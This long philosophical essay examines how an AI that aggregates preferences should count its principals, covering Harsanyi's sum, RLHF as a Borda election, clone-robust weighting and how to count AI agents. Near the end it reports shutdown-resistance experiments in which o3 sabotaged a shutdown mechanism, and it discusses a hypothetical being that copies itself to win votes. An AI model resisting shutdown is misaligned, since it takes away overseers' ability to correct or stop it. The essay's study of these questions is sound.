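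Both strategies can yield only whole numbers, because each relies on a yes-or-no question, either whether two experiences are unified or whether one state directly affects another. Schwitzgebel and Nelson, who mention the octopus and the Hogan twins as possible real exceptions, would expect these questions sometimes to have no yes-or-no answer. If an octopus's arms are only partly integrated with its brain, we might learn from better experiments exactly how much information passes between them and still not know whether there is one subject or nine.

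In *What if We Contain Multiple Morally Relevant Subjects?*, Crummett (2022) argues that typical adults may well also contain non-agential subjects, and that ethicists should take the possibility seriously. A non-agential subject exists within an organism and has morally significant experiences, but isn't responsible for what the organism voluntarily does. If Ann contains one, it might feel the dentist's drill without having taken part in her decision to go. Unlike the personite that ends tonight, which agreed to the visit, it may never have agreed to anything, and nobody could find out what it wants by asking Ann.

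## How should an AI that aggregates preferences count its principals?

A trustee can usually ask each beneficiary what he wants and treat the answer as one person's, however many subjects he may contain. An AI system that combines its principals' preferences by a formula needs a more definite way to count them. The best-known formula is a sum, and whoever builds the system has to decide how many terms it has.

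### Harsanyi's sum

A utility function assigns a number to each outcome according to how much someone prefers it. If her preferences are consistent in certain ways, she always chooses the gamble with the highest expected utility, which is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The economist John Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, argued that any reasonable way of combining the preferences of such people amounts to a weighted sum:

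U(x) = w₁U₁(x) + w₂U₂(x) + … + wₙUₙ(x)

Here U₁(x) is the utility of outcome x for the first person, w₁ is the weight of her preferences, and U(x) is the overall value of x. The weights are the same for every outcome.

Greaves sets out the conditions of Harsanyi's theorem in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*. Each individual's ranking of gambles and the overall ranking must fit expected utility theory. The overall ranking must also respect unanimity. If everyone ranks one gamble at least as high as another, it must rank at least as high overall, and if someone also strictly prefers it, it must rank strictly higher. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024), which criticises the use of the theorem in AI, adds that the individuals must agree about how likely the outcomes are.

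To see why these conditions lead to a sum, suppose that an AI ranks gambles on behalf of Ann and Bob. If two gambles have the same expected utility for Ann and the same for Bob, neither of them minds which one they get, so the AI must treat the gambles as equally good. The overall value of a gamble therefore depends only on its expected utility for Ann and for Bob. Now suppose that a fair coin decides which of two gambles they get. For each person, the expected utility of the toss is the average of the expected utilities of the two gambles. Because the AI's own ranking fits expected utility theory, the overall value of the toss must also be the average of the two overall values. The same holds for biased coins, with weighted averages. Only a weighted sum plus a constant preserves averages in this way. The constant doesn't affect the ranking, and unanimity makes the weights positive.

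According to *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026), Harsanyi's original proof contained a mistake, which led later writers to prove the theorem in various ways. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) shows that a ranking that nearly respects unanimity is still close to a weighted sum.

The theorem does not determine the weights. Harsanyi argued separately that they should be equal. He imagined someone who has to choose for a group and thinks it equally likely that she will turn out to be any of its members.

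Neither argument settles who the members are. Greaves assumes a finite, fixed population, which is reasonable because the theorem is about how to combine preferences, not whose preferences there are. But every condition still holds if we put all of Ann's candidates on the list, since each has consistent preferences and they all agree about what is likely. If 1,024 entries have the same preferences, only their combined weight affects the ranking, and the theorem allows that weight to be 1, 1,024 or anything in between. *Aggregation for potentially infinite populations without continuity or completeness* (2019) points out that we can also absorb the weights into the utility functions, so giving Ann a large weight is equivalent to giving her very large utilities.

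A theorem in *Aggregation of Models, Choices, Beliefs, and Preferences* (2021) has a similar gap. It derives a weighted sum from the condition that if two disjoint coalitions each prefer x to y, then so does their union. Two groups of Ann's candidates can be disjoint, with no candidate in both, yet share nearly all their matter. Under strict counting, the second group adds its weight to the first, although there is still only one human being.

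### Who is on the list in AI research?

Developers already combine people's preferences when they train chatbots by reinforcement learning from human feedback. Annotators compare pairs of answers, and the developers use these comparisons to train a reward model, which gives each answer a score. The developers then train the chatbot to produce answers that score well.

In their survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain that fitting one reward model to people who disagree is a way of holding an election among them. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, the scores rank answers by Borda count, a voting method that here scores each answer by the probability that a randomly drawn annotator prefers it to a randomly drawn alternative. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) calls this the "hidden ballot" in the training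 process.

Much recent work tries to make explicit how AI systems count people's preferences. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) derives training methods that maximise total welfare while limiting the harm to any individual or group. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) treats whose interests count as one of three separate sources of misalignment, along with badly specified objectives and unequal information. Its principals include developers, users, regulators and the people a system affects. According to *Constructive Alignment* (2026), formal models with several principals show that no single objective can satisfy all of them at once.

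This research is about who belongs on the list of principals and how to settle their disagreements. Apparently nobody has yet proposed a rule for principals who share a body, so the cases below are illustrations and don't describe how any existing system behaves.

### Ann, Bob and the surplus votes

Suppose an AI system spends a shared budget for Ann and Bob. Ann has ten loose skin cells, so there are 1,024 candidates for her, and Bob has twelve, so there are 4,096 for him. Ann prefers option A by 3 units of utility, and Bob prefers option B by 1. This assumes that a unit means the same for both of them, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think needs a justification that utility theory alone can't supply.

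If the AI gives every candidate equal weight, A gets 1,024 × 3 = 3,072 and B gets 4,096 × 1 = 4,096, so it chooses B. If it counts one person per cluster, A gets 3 and B gets 1, so it chooses A. If Bob had only eleven loose cells, equal weighting would also favour A, by 3,072 to 2,048, so one skin cell on his arm decides how the AI spends the money.

Harsanyi's argument for equal weights doesn't help here, because its result depends on whether we count all the candidates or only Ann and Bob. If someone is equally likely to be any of the 5,120 candidates, she has a 20 per cent chance of being one of Ann's and an 80 per cent chance of being one of Bob's. She expects to gain 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 from A and 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 from B, so she picks B. If she is equally likely to be Ann or Bob, she expects to gain 1.5 from A and 0.5 from B, so she picks A.

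The table compares six aggregation rules.

| Aggregation rule | Total for A | Total for B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict count: every candidate has a weight of 1 | 3,072 | 4,096 | B |
| One per cluster: keep one representative and ignore the rest | 3 | 1 | A |
| Agreement across precisifications: act only if one option wins however we make "person" exact | 3 every time | 1 every time | A |
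| Split weight: divide a weight of 1 equally within each cluster | 3 | 1 | A |
| Shared preferences counted once, however many candidates have them | 3 | 1 | A |
| Overlap weights: give each candidate a weight of 1 divided by its summed overlap with all candidates, itself included | about 3 | about 1 | A |

All the rules except strict counting agree. Suppose that everyone in a cluster prefers an option by the same amount, u, and that the weights in the cluster add up to 1. The cluster then contributes u to the total however we divide the weight, because u times the sum of the weights is u. Keeping one representative and splitting the weight are two ways of dividing it. For a supervaluationist, one candidate per cluster is a person on each precisification. There are 1,024 × 4,096 = 4,194,304 ways of choosing one candidate for Ann and one for Bob, and the result is 3 against 1 on all of them.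 Someone who counts shared preferences once finds one preference in Ann's brain and one in Bob's, and so gets the same result.

Overlap weights give almost exactly the same result. If we measure overlap as we did for the shifted rows of units, and Ann has 10 trillion cells that are clearly hers and 10 loose ones, any two of her candidates overlap by at least 10 trillion / (10 trillion + 10). Each candidate's overlaps therefore sum to very nearly 1,024, so its weight is very close to 1/1,024. Ann's weights sum to more than 1, but by at most about one part in a trillion.

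So a designer who rejects strict counting doesn't have to choose among the other rules in ordinary cases, or decide whether supervaluationism is true or whether pains have more than one subject. This won't help a designer who accepts mental manyism and agrees with Segal that every subject's interests count separately, since he has a reason to want a count of 3,072 against 4,096.

Some ways of reconciling preferences don't add them up. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues mention placing all the weight on whoever objects most strongly, and giving some people a veto. Ann objects to B by 3 and Bob objects to A by only 1, so under the first rule the AI would choose A whether Ann and Bob are two principals or 5,120. The drawback is that one unusual candidate who objects strongly enough always prevails, whereas a single dissenter among 4,096 has little effect on a sum.

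### When the candidates disagree

The rules give different results once the candidates in a cluster want different things. Suppose an AI manages Manuel's savings together with Ann's before an operation that will turn him into two men, Lefty and Righty. The AI has to choose between two plans. Plan A is 4 units better than plan B for Lefty and 2 units worse for Righty, and Ann prefers plan B by 1.5 units. For simplicity, nobody has any loose cells, so Lefty and Righty are the only candidates for being Manuel.

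| Aggregation rule | Total for A | Total for B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict count | 4 | 3.5 | A |
| One per cluster, represented by Lefty | 4 | 1.5 | A |
| One per cluster, represented by Righty | 0 | 3.5 | B |
| Agreement across precisifications | 4 or 0 | 1.5 or 3.5 | none |
| Split weight | 2 | 2.5 | B |
| Shared preferences counted once | 4 | 3.5 | A |
| Overlap weights, measured over whole lives | 3.14 | 3.07 | A |
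| Overlap weights, measured today | 2 | 2.5 | B |

Counting shared preferences once doesn't change the strict count here, because Lefty and Righty have separate stakes in their later lives. Overlap weights depend on whether we measure the two men's whole lives or only the present. Over their whole lives they overlap by about 0.27, so each has a weight of 1/1.27, or about 0.79. Today they overlap completely, so each has a weight of one half.

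Keeping one representative looks worst in this case because it gives the other man no weight, and nothing justifies the choice of which man to keep. It also breaks Harsanyi's unanimity condition if both men are on the list. If Righty strictly prefers one plan and everyone else is indifferent, that plan should rank higher, but an AI that listens only to Lefty and Ann will rank the plans equally. Splitting the weight avoids this, because each man's wishes still affect the ranking. But a defender of Lewis's view, on which Lefty and Righty were two persons all along, will ask why each should have only half a say today over the money he alone will live on after the operation.

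Requiring agreement across precisifications gives no answer here, which may be the right result. If an AI learns that its choice depends on an arbitrary way of counting, it could refer the choice to the people concerned. But Lefty and Righty can't be consulted separately before the operation, and leaving the savings where they are also favours somebody. The rule can also fail to give an answer when it is unclear how many clusters there are. Suppose that two linked minds could equally well count as one subject or two, that each prefers B by 2, and that Ann prefers A by 3. A wins by 3 to 2 if there is one subject, and B wins by 4 to 3 if there are two.

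### What overlap weights get wrong

Overlap weights have the advantage of needing no threshold. The other ways of reducing the count first sort the candidates into clusters, and because almost-identity isn't transitive, there can be several equally good ways to sort them. The three shifted objects that counted as either one or two under almost-identity have overlap weights of 0.37, 0.36 and 0.37, which add up to 1.09. For the row of twenty-one objects, where answers ranged from one to eleven, the weights add up to 1.92, and the row is exactly long enough to hold two of the objects end to end. These totals are sensible if we allow fractional counts.

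The trouble starts when we add a fusion of two separate people. Suppose Ann and Bob are the same size, don't overlap and, for now, have one candidate each. Each candidate has a weight of 1, so the total is 2. If we add their fusion, it overlaps each of them by one half. The summed overlap is then 1.5 for Ann, 1.5 for Bob and 2 for the fusion, so the weights are 0.67, 0.67 and 0.5. Adding a candidate has lowered the total to 1.83.

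Adding a fusion of people to the list of principals could change what the AI does. Suppose Ann and Bob each prefer A by 1, and Carol, who belongs to no fusion, prefers B by 1.5. A wins by 2 to 1.5. If somebody adds the fusion of Ann and Bob to the list, their combined weighted preference for A falls to 1.33 and B wins. The fusion has a weight of 0.5 but no preferences, so its weight doesn't count toward either option.

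The problem gets worse if we bring back the loose cells. If Ann has 1,024 candidates and Bob has 4,096, there are 4,194,304 ways to fuse one of hers with one of his. These fusions overlap one another almost completely, and each overlaps each of Ann's and Bob's candidates by about half. Nearly all the weight goes to the fusions. Ann's candidates together weigh about 0.0005 and Bob's about 0.0019, so Bob counts about four times as much as Ann, and the AI chooses B after all.

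One remedy is to count only candidates that have preferences of their own. This excludes the fusion of two strangers, such as Ann and Bob, which presumably has none. The remedy fails if some large things made of people have minds too.

### Minds inside minds

In *Fuzzy, Nested Minds Problematize Utilitarian Aggregation*, Tomasik (2015) considers the possibility that small minds make up larger ones. His main example is the China brain, a thought experiment in which the people of China carry out the workings of one large mind by telephone. The citizens remain conscious, so there are at least two levels of mind. We could count every citizen and then add the collective mind, perhaps with a different weight. But if one citizen's contribution isn't essential, "China minus one person" seems to be a mind as well, which raises the problem of the many with people in place of droplets.

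With overlap weights, adding the collective mind would again lower the total. If n people of equal size make up a larger mind, the total falls below n by 1/2 − 1/(n + 1), which is 0.17 for two people and nearly 0.5 for a billion. It is hard to see why adding a mind should reduce the number of minds.

Tomasik considers several other ways to carry out the addition:

- Count only the smallest minds, or only the largest. This leaves out either the collective mind or the citizens, although both are conscious.
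- Count every subset of the universe. If the observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ atoms, there are 2 to the power 10⁸⁰ subsets, and some of them combine half of one brain with half of another on the far side of the planet.
- Count only connected subsets. This still includes a person's body together with a cubic centimetre of air in front of his forehead, and astronomically many similar variations.
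- Describe the processing that each kind of feeling involves, and count the smallest systems that carry it out.
- Give up on separate individuals and value the universe as a whole.

Counting the smallest system that fits a template is the most promising of these, and Tomasik agrees, though he worries that there could be as many templates as subsets. It excludes the air and Ann's loose skin cells, since her brain can feel pain without them. But Unger's point about candidates of equal size still applies. If a brain can feel pain without any one of its neurons but not without any two, it contains as many smallest systems as neurons.

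Tomasik ultimately keeps what he calls the "hacky" approach. He chooses the levels that stand out, identifies the unified individuals at each level, weights them by how sentient they seem, and adds them up. An AI designer who gives one vote to each human user is doing much the same. The approach has no deep justification, but the count does not change with how many of a person's skin cells are loose.

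Nested principals can arise in practice, because LaCroix's principals include both companies and the people affected by what companies do. Suppose an AI works for a firm and its hundred employees, and the firm's stated preference is whatever most employees voted for. Adding the firm as another principal counts the majority's wishes twice. Although no organism contains another here, the AI's designers still have to decide whether to count a group in addition to its members.

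We could also limit double counting directly. If two minds and their fusion all qualify as minds, we might count any two of the three but never all three. This gives a total of 2, where overlap weights gave 1.83, but we still have to decide which two to count. Or we might let each neuron contribute to many minds but help to distinguish at most one. The number of minds would then grow at most roughly in proportion to the number of neurons, instead of doubling with each added neuron. Someone with 10 per cent more neurons might still count for up to about 10 per cent more, which is unequal but far less so than under strict counting.

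A designer who isn't sure which way of counting is right might average the methods, weighted by her credence in each. The strict count is so large that it can dominate the average even if she hardly believes in it. With a credence of 1 per cent in strict counting and 99 per cent in one per cluster, A gets 0.01 × 3,072 + 0.99 × 3, or about 33.7, and B gets 0.01 × 4,096 + 0.99 × 1, or about 41.9, so the AI chooses B. Any credence in strict counting above about 0.2 per cent gives the same result, and with thousands of loose cells a much smaller credence would be enough. She can avoid this by scaling each method's weights to the same total before averaging, but that already assumes that a method should get no extra influence because it produces a higher count.

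### Clones in voting theory

Voting theorists have long studied a similar problem about options on a ballot. In 1987, Nicolaus Tideman introduced independence of clones, the requirement that adding a near-copy of an option should not change the result. Borda count, in which each voter's ranking gives an option one point for every option below it, doesn't meet this requirement. Suppose three voters prefer A to B and two prefer B to A, so A wins by 3 points to 2. Now someone adds B*, which every voter ranks just below B. A gets two points from each of its three supporters, for a total of 6. B gets one point from each of those three voters and two from each of the others, for a total of 7. B now wins, although nobody has changed their mind about A and B.

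Because the standard method of training chatbots resembles Borda count, it has the same weakness. In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) used language models to write descriptions of Paris and to simulate annotators who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. The standard method gave the highest average score to answers about romance, but after the researchers added near-copies of some answers, it gave the highest to answers about art. They then weighted each answer by how much of the space of possible answers lies closer to it than to any other answer in the dataset, so that near-copies share the weight of their region. With those weights, adding the copies hardly changed the scores.

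But the problem of the many multiplies voters, not options. The matching requirement for voters is false-name-proofness, which means that nobody should gain by voting under several names. In *Breaking the Illusion of Artificial Consensus*, Berriaud, Wangsutthitham and Wattenhofer (2026) distinguish the two requirements and develop a method for reducing the influence of near-identical posts on social media. They link any two posts that are closer together than some limit, and treat posts with exactly the same links as one class. Each class gets an equal share of the influence, split equally among its members. The final weights are an average over a range of limits.

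We can adapt this to Ann and Bob by taking the distance between two candidates to be 1 minus their overlap. At almost every limit below 1, all of Ann's candidates form one class and all of Bob's form another, so Ann and Bob each have half the influence and A wins. At a limit of zero, every candidate is a class of its own, which is strict counting, but this one setting has a negligible effect on the average. The method only divides a fixed total of influence, so it can't determine how many persons there are, but it is enough for choosing between A and B.

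The method depends on measuring the right sort of closeness. Halpern and colleagues say that such methods shift the designer's task from detecting duplicates to specifying when things count as close. Similar content is a good sign that two posts are duplicates, but similar opinions are a very bad sign that two voters are. Two strangers who agree about everything should still have two votes, just as two strangers with indistinguishable headaches are two sufferers. An AI that merged principals because they make the same choices might give a whole political party one vote. For principals, the relevant closeness must be sharing a body or a brain.

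Berriaud and Wattenhofer (2025), in *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces*, prove that three attractive requirements conflict even with the right measure. Interchangeable elements should have equal weights, nearly identical elements should have nearly equal weights, and replacing an element with several near-copies should leave their combined weight about the same. Suppose Bob has one candidate and Ann has three, X, Y and Z, and that Y and Z are much closer to each other than either is to X. Bob should get half the weight. X and the pair should share the other half, which gives X a quarter and Y and Z an eighth each. If X, Y and Z are instead equally far apart, they should get a sixth each. In both cases Ann's candidates can be as close together as we like, so X and Y can be almost exactly alike and still have weights of a quarter and an eighth, which violates the second requirement.

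This matters little for Ann, because we only need her total to be right and can give up the requirement about copies inside her cluster. It matters more for people who partly overlap, because we can't say where one cluster stops. Suppose we use overlap weights for two linked people who overlap by one half. If each has a single candidate, each gets a weight of 0.67. If one has 1,024 candidates and the other 4,096, their totals are 0.33 and 0.89, so loose skin cells again make one person count for more than the other. We could prevent this by splitting a weight of 1 among each person's candidates before comparing the two people, but we would first have to say which candidates belong to which person, and overlap weights were appealing because they made that unnecessary.

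### Does learning from behaviour avoid the problem?

In practice, an AI usually learns what people want by watching what they choose. When Ann presses a button for option A, the 1,024 candidates for being Ann press it together, and the system records one press. Nobody has to assign the candidates weights, because they produce only one stream of acts.

In the most common model of such learning, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe it, people usually but not always pick what they prefer. If Ann prefers A to B by d units, she chooses A with probability e^(βd)/(1 + e^(βd)), where β measures how reliably she follows her preferences. With β = 1, Ann chooses A about 95 per cent of the time, and Bob, who prefers B by 1, chooses A about 27 per cent of the time. If the developers sample both equally, A wins 61 per cent of the comparisons. If they sampled Bob four times as often, to match the number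 of candidates, A would win only 41 per cent.

So equal sampling gives the everyday answer only because the developers sampled human beings equally. If Ann preferred A by 3,072 units and β were 1/1,024, she would choose A exactly as often as if she preferred it by 3 units and β were 1. No record of her choices could show whether they reflect one preference of 3 units or the combined preferences of 1,024 candidates. The system's designers have to fix the scale, and when they assume that everyone's β is the same, they also assume that everyone counts once.

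The records also track accounts and usage rather than people. A couple who share one account look like a single principal, and a man with two accounts looks like two. Someone who uses the system every hour supplies far more data than someone who uses it once a year, and so has more influence on what it learns unless the developers correct for this. These departures from one vote per person are much larger than anything skin cells could cause, and they are easier to fix.

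In other cases, a single stream of acts leaves out what matters. Manuel's choices before his operation are also Lefty's and Righty's, so an AI that watches him can't learn that their interests will conflict. The non-agential subjects that Crummett describes never choose anything, so they leave no record. The Hogan twins can jointly control some of their limbs, and if they press a button with one of these, the record doesn't show whether one or both wanted the result.

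An AI can also make the opposite mistake, because one body can produce two streams. A split-brain patient may write different answers with her two hands, and a model that assumes one chooser per body will treat this as noise and lower its estimate of β. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) makes a similar complaint about chatbot training, where developers often treat disagreement between people as noise rather than as a real conflict of views. But treating the patient's two hands as two principals may not be an improvement, since Schechter holds that she is one person even if she is two subjects. An AI that serves her has to count her as either one principal or two, and watching her hands for longer won't show which is right.

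## How should AI agents be counted when they are the principals?

All the candidates for being Ann share one body, and none of them is also a candidate for being Bob. So a system that treats each living body as one principal rarely goes wrong outside cases like Manuel and the Hogan twins. There is no such default for AI agents, meaning AI systems that carry out tasks on their own. One program can run in a thousand places at once, and the chips that run it can change during a single conversation. Anyone whose principals include AI agents therefore has to decide what one agent is before counting them.

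### Can an AI agent be a principal?

At least one leading developer already allows AI agents to be principals. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, which the company uses in training, describes how it wants its AI model, Claude, to behave. *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026) reported the document's release on 21 January. Anthropic defines principals as those whose instructions Claude should give weight to and on whose behalf it should act. The three kinds are Anthropic itself, the operators who build products on Claude, and the users who talk to it. Whether someone is an operator or a user depends on their role in the conversation, not on what kind of entity they are.

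Claude can divide a large task among other instances of itself, called subagents. The instance that instructs them, the orchestrator, is an operator or user for each subagent, so an AI agent can be a principal. The subagents aren't the orchestrator's principals, though. It should treat the results they send back as information, not instructions, so seventeen subagents that all recommend the same thing can't outvote it. Other AI agents in a conversation might not be principals either. If Claude negotiates for Ann with an agent that negotiates for Bob, Bob's agent isn't Claude's principal, even if it is another instance of Claude.

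Anthropic can define these roles without a rule for counting, because Claude isn't supposed to add up its principals' preferences. Claude gives most trust to Anthropic, then to operators, then to users, with exceptions in each direction. An orchestrator usually passes on what someone else wants. If Ann asks for a flight and the orchestrator instructs seventeen subagents to find one, still only one person wants to fly. Counting the orchestrator as well as Ann would be like counting a firm as well as the employees whose vote it reports. So when agents act only as delegates, a system that combines preferences can trace each instruction back to a human and count that person once.

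This doesn't work if an agent itself has something at stake. Anthropic distinguishes principals from those whose interests Claude should consider, such as other people in the conversation. So an AI agent could be a principal without having interests, or have interests without being anybody's principal. Anthropic says it is uncertain whether Claude has any kind of consciousness or moral status. If some AI agents have interests that matter, we need to know how many such agents there are, and we can't find that out by tracing their instructions back to Ann.

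### Model, instance or conversation

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib 2026) begins with a story set in 2030. You let an assistant called Claude 6.1-Agent improve your slow internet connection, and it makes seventeen copies of itself. Some copies test the network, and others consult a service built on a rival company's model. A group of small, cheap agents probes your router and nearby access points, while the system that runs your home appliances coordinates the work. Three months later the FBI arrives, because your network has been using a defence contractor's network. The small agents no longer exist. The records show that a particular build of Claude approved one of the proposed routings, but nobody admits to running it.

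Arbel and colleagues, two legal scholars and a philosopher, ask how many AI actors there are in this story. Even if we consider only the assistant and its copies, we could count at least three different things.

| Unit | What makes it one | Number in the story | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | The same weights, the numbers that training produces | 1 | Copies with different instructions may work against each other |
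| Instance | One running copy | 18 | It may exist for only a few minutes, and the others may pursue exactly the same goals |
| Conversation | One continuing record of messages | 18, if each copy keeps its own | It can move between chips, and an updated model can take it over |

If the eighteen are one agent because they began as identical copies, we have to explain how one agent can have eighteen separate memories. If they are eighteen agents because of those memories, we have to say whether they are still eighteen after they pool what they have learned. Arbel and colleagues add that an agent may gradually receive new weights, standing instructions and conversations until nothing of the original remains.

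Measuring overlap doesn't settle the count either. Suppose a model's weights fill 1,000 gigabytes and each conversation adds one gigabyte of its own. If all eighteen conversations use a single stored copy of the weights, any two of them share 1,000 of their 1,002 gigabytes, and the overlap weights from the last section add up to almost exactly 1. If each conversation runs on a separate machine with its own copy, they share nothing and the total is 18. An engineer could switch from one arrangement to the other to save electricity, without changing anything the agents do, so the count would depend on something as irrelevant as Ann's loose skin cells.

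Sutton's proposal to count things by the jobs they do avoids this, since it doesn't matter where anyone stores the weights. But each of the eighteen has its own small job, and together they have the single job of fixing your connection. We can describe people's work both ways too, but we can count the people without first choosing a description.

The choice of unit already has practical consequences. Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights of its models, partly because some models act to avoid being shut down. Arbel and colleagues point out that this commitment will work as intended only if the weights are the right unit. If the agent that resists shutdown is a single conversation, with goals that come from that conversation, preserving the weights does not help it.

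Experiments that Palisade Research reported in 2025 give a hint about how models treat the question. OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial trials. It resisted less when told to allow "the machine" to be shut down instead of "yourself", but the other models tested didn't show this effect. Models that already resisted did so more often when the prompt described the computer as hosting their only copy. Arbel and colleagues take this to suggest that some models extend their concern for themselves to their copies. That is possible, but the evidence is weak, because a model that has learned from human writing may instead be continuing a story about a threatened character, more dramatically when the threat sounds more final.

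### Which human, and which agent?

Arbel and colleagues divide the legal problem into two parts. One part, thin identity, connects an AI's act to the human behind it, much as banks have to know who their customers are. Suppose someone tricked an AI into hijacking home networks. Thin identity would let investigators trace every act by the swarm of agents back to that person, so they wouldn't need to know how many agents there were.

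Thick identity distinguishes the agents from one another, so that the law can reward or penalise the one that acted. Arbel and colleagues think this is necessary because people who delegate work to an AI can't check every decision it makes. They compare a legal system without thick identity to one in which only Wal-Mart, and never the employee, could be held liable for an employee's killing spree. They use "agent" for anything that behaves as if it were pursuing fairly coherent goals. If a fine would leave it with less money for those goals, a competent agent will tend to avoid whatever leads to the fine, even if it feels nothing.

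Arbel and colleagues use identical twins, Anna and Betty, to illustrate what thick identity has to track. Whenever either twin misbehaves, Anna gets the blame. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna won't deter Betty, so the law has to treat them as two agents. But suppose each twin is satisfied as long as one of them gets what she wants. Anna will then willingly confess to everything Betty does and transfer her own property to Betty before a court can seize it. The only way to deter such twins is to punish both, so the law has to treat them as one agent. Arbel and colleagues conclude that the number of agents must follow the structure of the agents' goals.

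This seems right for deterrence, but the example also shows that we can't use thick identity to count persons. Even if the twins' goals merge completely, they are still two women, who can each have a headache and should each have a vote. An AI dividing a budget between them would be wrong to give them a single share because they cooperate so well. The same was true of the strangers in the last section who agree on everything. So if AI agents have interests of their own, we can't assume that eighteen copies with one goal have only one agent's worth of interests.

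### A company run by AI agents

Arbel and colleagues propose a new kind of legal entity, the algorithmic corporation or "A-corp". Like an ordinary company, it could own property, make contracts, and sue or be sued. Human owners would have to register it under their own names, but AI agents would run it.

One AI manager would receive a private key, a secret code for signing acts in the A-corp's name. It could give other agents more limited permissions. In the story about the slow connection, one copy might be allowed to inspect the network settings but not change them, and another to spend up to $100. Banks and other businesses would check each signature against a public registry. A court would treat a signed act as the A-corp's, so a judge wouldn't have to ask whether the agent that signed it still existed.

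Registration gives the law a way to trace AI agents' acts to their human owners, provided that agents can't avoid registering. Arbel and colleagues doubt that the market alone would get agents to register, because a pedestrian hit by an AI-driven car never chose whom to deal with, and some customers prefer not to know whom they are dealing with. They think the law should eventually require AI agents to register before they take significant actions in public.

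The proposal describes A-corps as "markets for personal identity", in which thick identity is supposed to emerge without anyone having to decide what an agent is. An AI agent needs money and computing power to achieve any goal, and it would hold these through the A-corp. A manager that gave its key to an agent with different goals could lose everything, so it would share full control only with agents whose goals it trusted. Managers that misjudged this would run out of money, and their A-corps would disappear. The surviving A-corps would each behave like a single agent with stable goals.

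This part of the proposal is a prediction. Arbel and colleagues have built an online simulation in which language models react to changing legal penalties, but it only tests whether models respond to incentives. It doesn't show that groups of them would sort themselves into stable units. Human companies offer some support for the prediction, since founders share control cautiously and badly run firms fail. But the sorting would probably be imperfect, because plenty of companies survive for decades with managers who disagree about the company's purpose.

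### Whose preferences does an A-corp express?

Suppose the sorting works. Arbel and colleagues describe two conversations with the same model, one with instructions to book a flight to Istanbul and the other to Copenhagen. If the Istanbul agent holds the key, it might allow the Copenhagen agent only to compare the prices of cars to the airport. The Copenhagen agent might accept, because it can't book anything without an A-corp. The law would then apply to one actor with one goal, and if that actor committed fraud, the victim would know whom to sue.

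Now suppose that both agents have interests that matter, that the first prefers Istanbul by 1 unit, and that the second prefers Copenhagen by 4. If we count the A-corp as one principal and ask what it prefers, we will book Istanbul, and the stronger preference won't count. The Copenhagen agent cooperates because it has no better option, so its cooperation isn't evidence that it has come to share the other's goal. We could instead count the agents inside the A-corp separately, but then we must again choose whether to count models, instances or conversations.

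The A-corp therefore identifies who is liable but not whose preferences count. Arbel and colleagues say that whether AI desires matter morally is irrelevant to their argument, and they admit that an instance might care about its own survival as well as its A-corp's. The number of A-corps would be a poor guide to the number of principals for two further reasons.

Giving each A-corp a vote would raise two problems. The first is that anybody with enough money can register more of them. Arbel and colleagues expect fees, capital requirements and the inconvenience of running many companies to discourage agents from setting up an A-corp for every instance. That may be enough to keep the registry manageable, but people could still buy votes by registering more A-corps. The second is that every A-corp has a human owner. As Arbel and colleagues note, an owner whose wishes differ from the AI manager's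 could take all the assets and close the company. A manager under that threat may well express the owner's preferences, so counting both would count the owner twice.

### Copying oneself for votes

Even if we knew exactly which AI agents were persons, we would face a problem that doesn't arise with human beings. In *The Full Rights Dilemma for A.I. Systems of Debatable Personhood*, Schwitzgebel (2023) imagines a "fission-fusion monster", a being with a mind like ours that can divide and merge at will. On Monday it is one individual. On Tuesday it divides into a thousand duplicates, which go about their tasks. On Wednesday they recombine into one individual that remembers everything they did. On Thursday it divides into a thousand again, and 200 of these lead separate lives and never merge back.

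Suppose a town of a thousand people votes on whether to build a park. The people favour it by 600 to 400, and the monster opposes it. If the town votes on Monday, the park wins by 600 to 401. If it votes on Tuesday and each of the monster's thousand duplicates has a vote, the park loses by 1,400 to 600. By Wednesday the monster is one voter again, but the decision stands. The same trick would work for anything the town distributes in equal shares, such as cash payments or college places.

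The town could give the thousand duplicates one vote to share, which removes the advantage of duplicating. But the 200 who stay separate would then each have a thousandth of a vote for the rest of their lives, and a thousandth of any payment. Schwitzgebel points out that they would be poor and underrepresented unless they merged back, and that merging might be much like a death sentence, since each would stop existing as a separate individual.

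The methods that voting theorists use against duplicates don't resolve this. For human principals, the relevant closeness was sharing a body or a brain. The 200 needn't share either, and after a few years they may no longer agree about much. They do all descend from a being that had one vote. Giving them a single shared vote on that basis would prevent tactical division, but it would punish them for how they came into existence. Harsanyi's theorem doesn't help either, because it assumes a fixed list of people, and here one of the people can add to the list.

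The town might treat duplicates as it treats children, and give them a full vote only after they have lived separately for, say, eighteen years. Parents of large families don't have to divide one vote among their children, so it isn't objectionable in itself for one person to give rise to many votes. Tuesday's vote is objectionable because the monster created its supporters overnight, without effort, and with opinions identical to its own. A long delay would give the duplicates time to form their own opinions. But the 200 would have to wait a long time for their rights, and a monster could still divide now and collect the votes later. To rule out this strategy entirely, the town would have to deny independent duplicates a full vote forever, which would leave the 200 as fractions of citizens.

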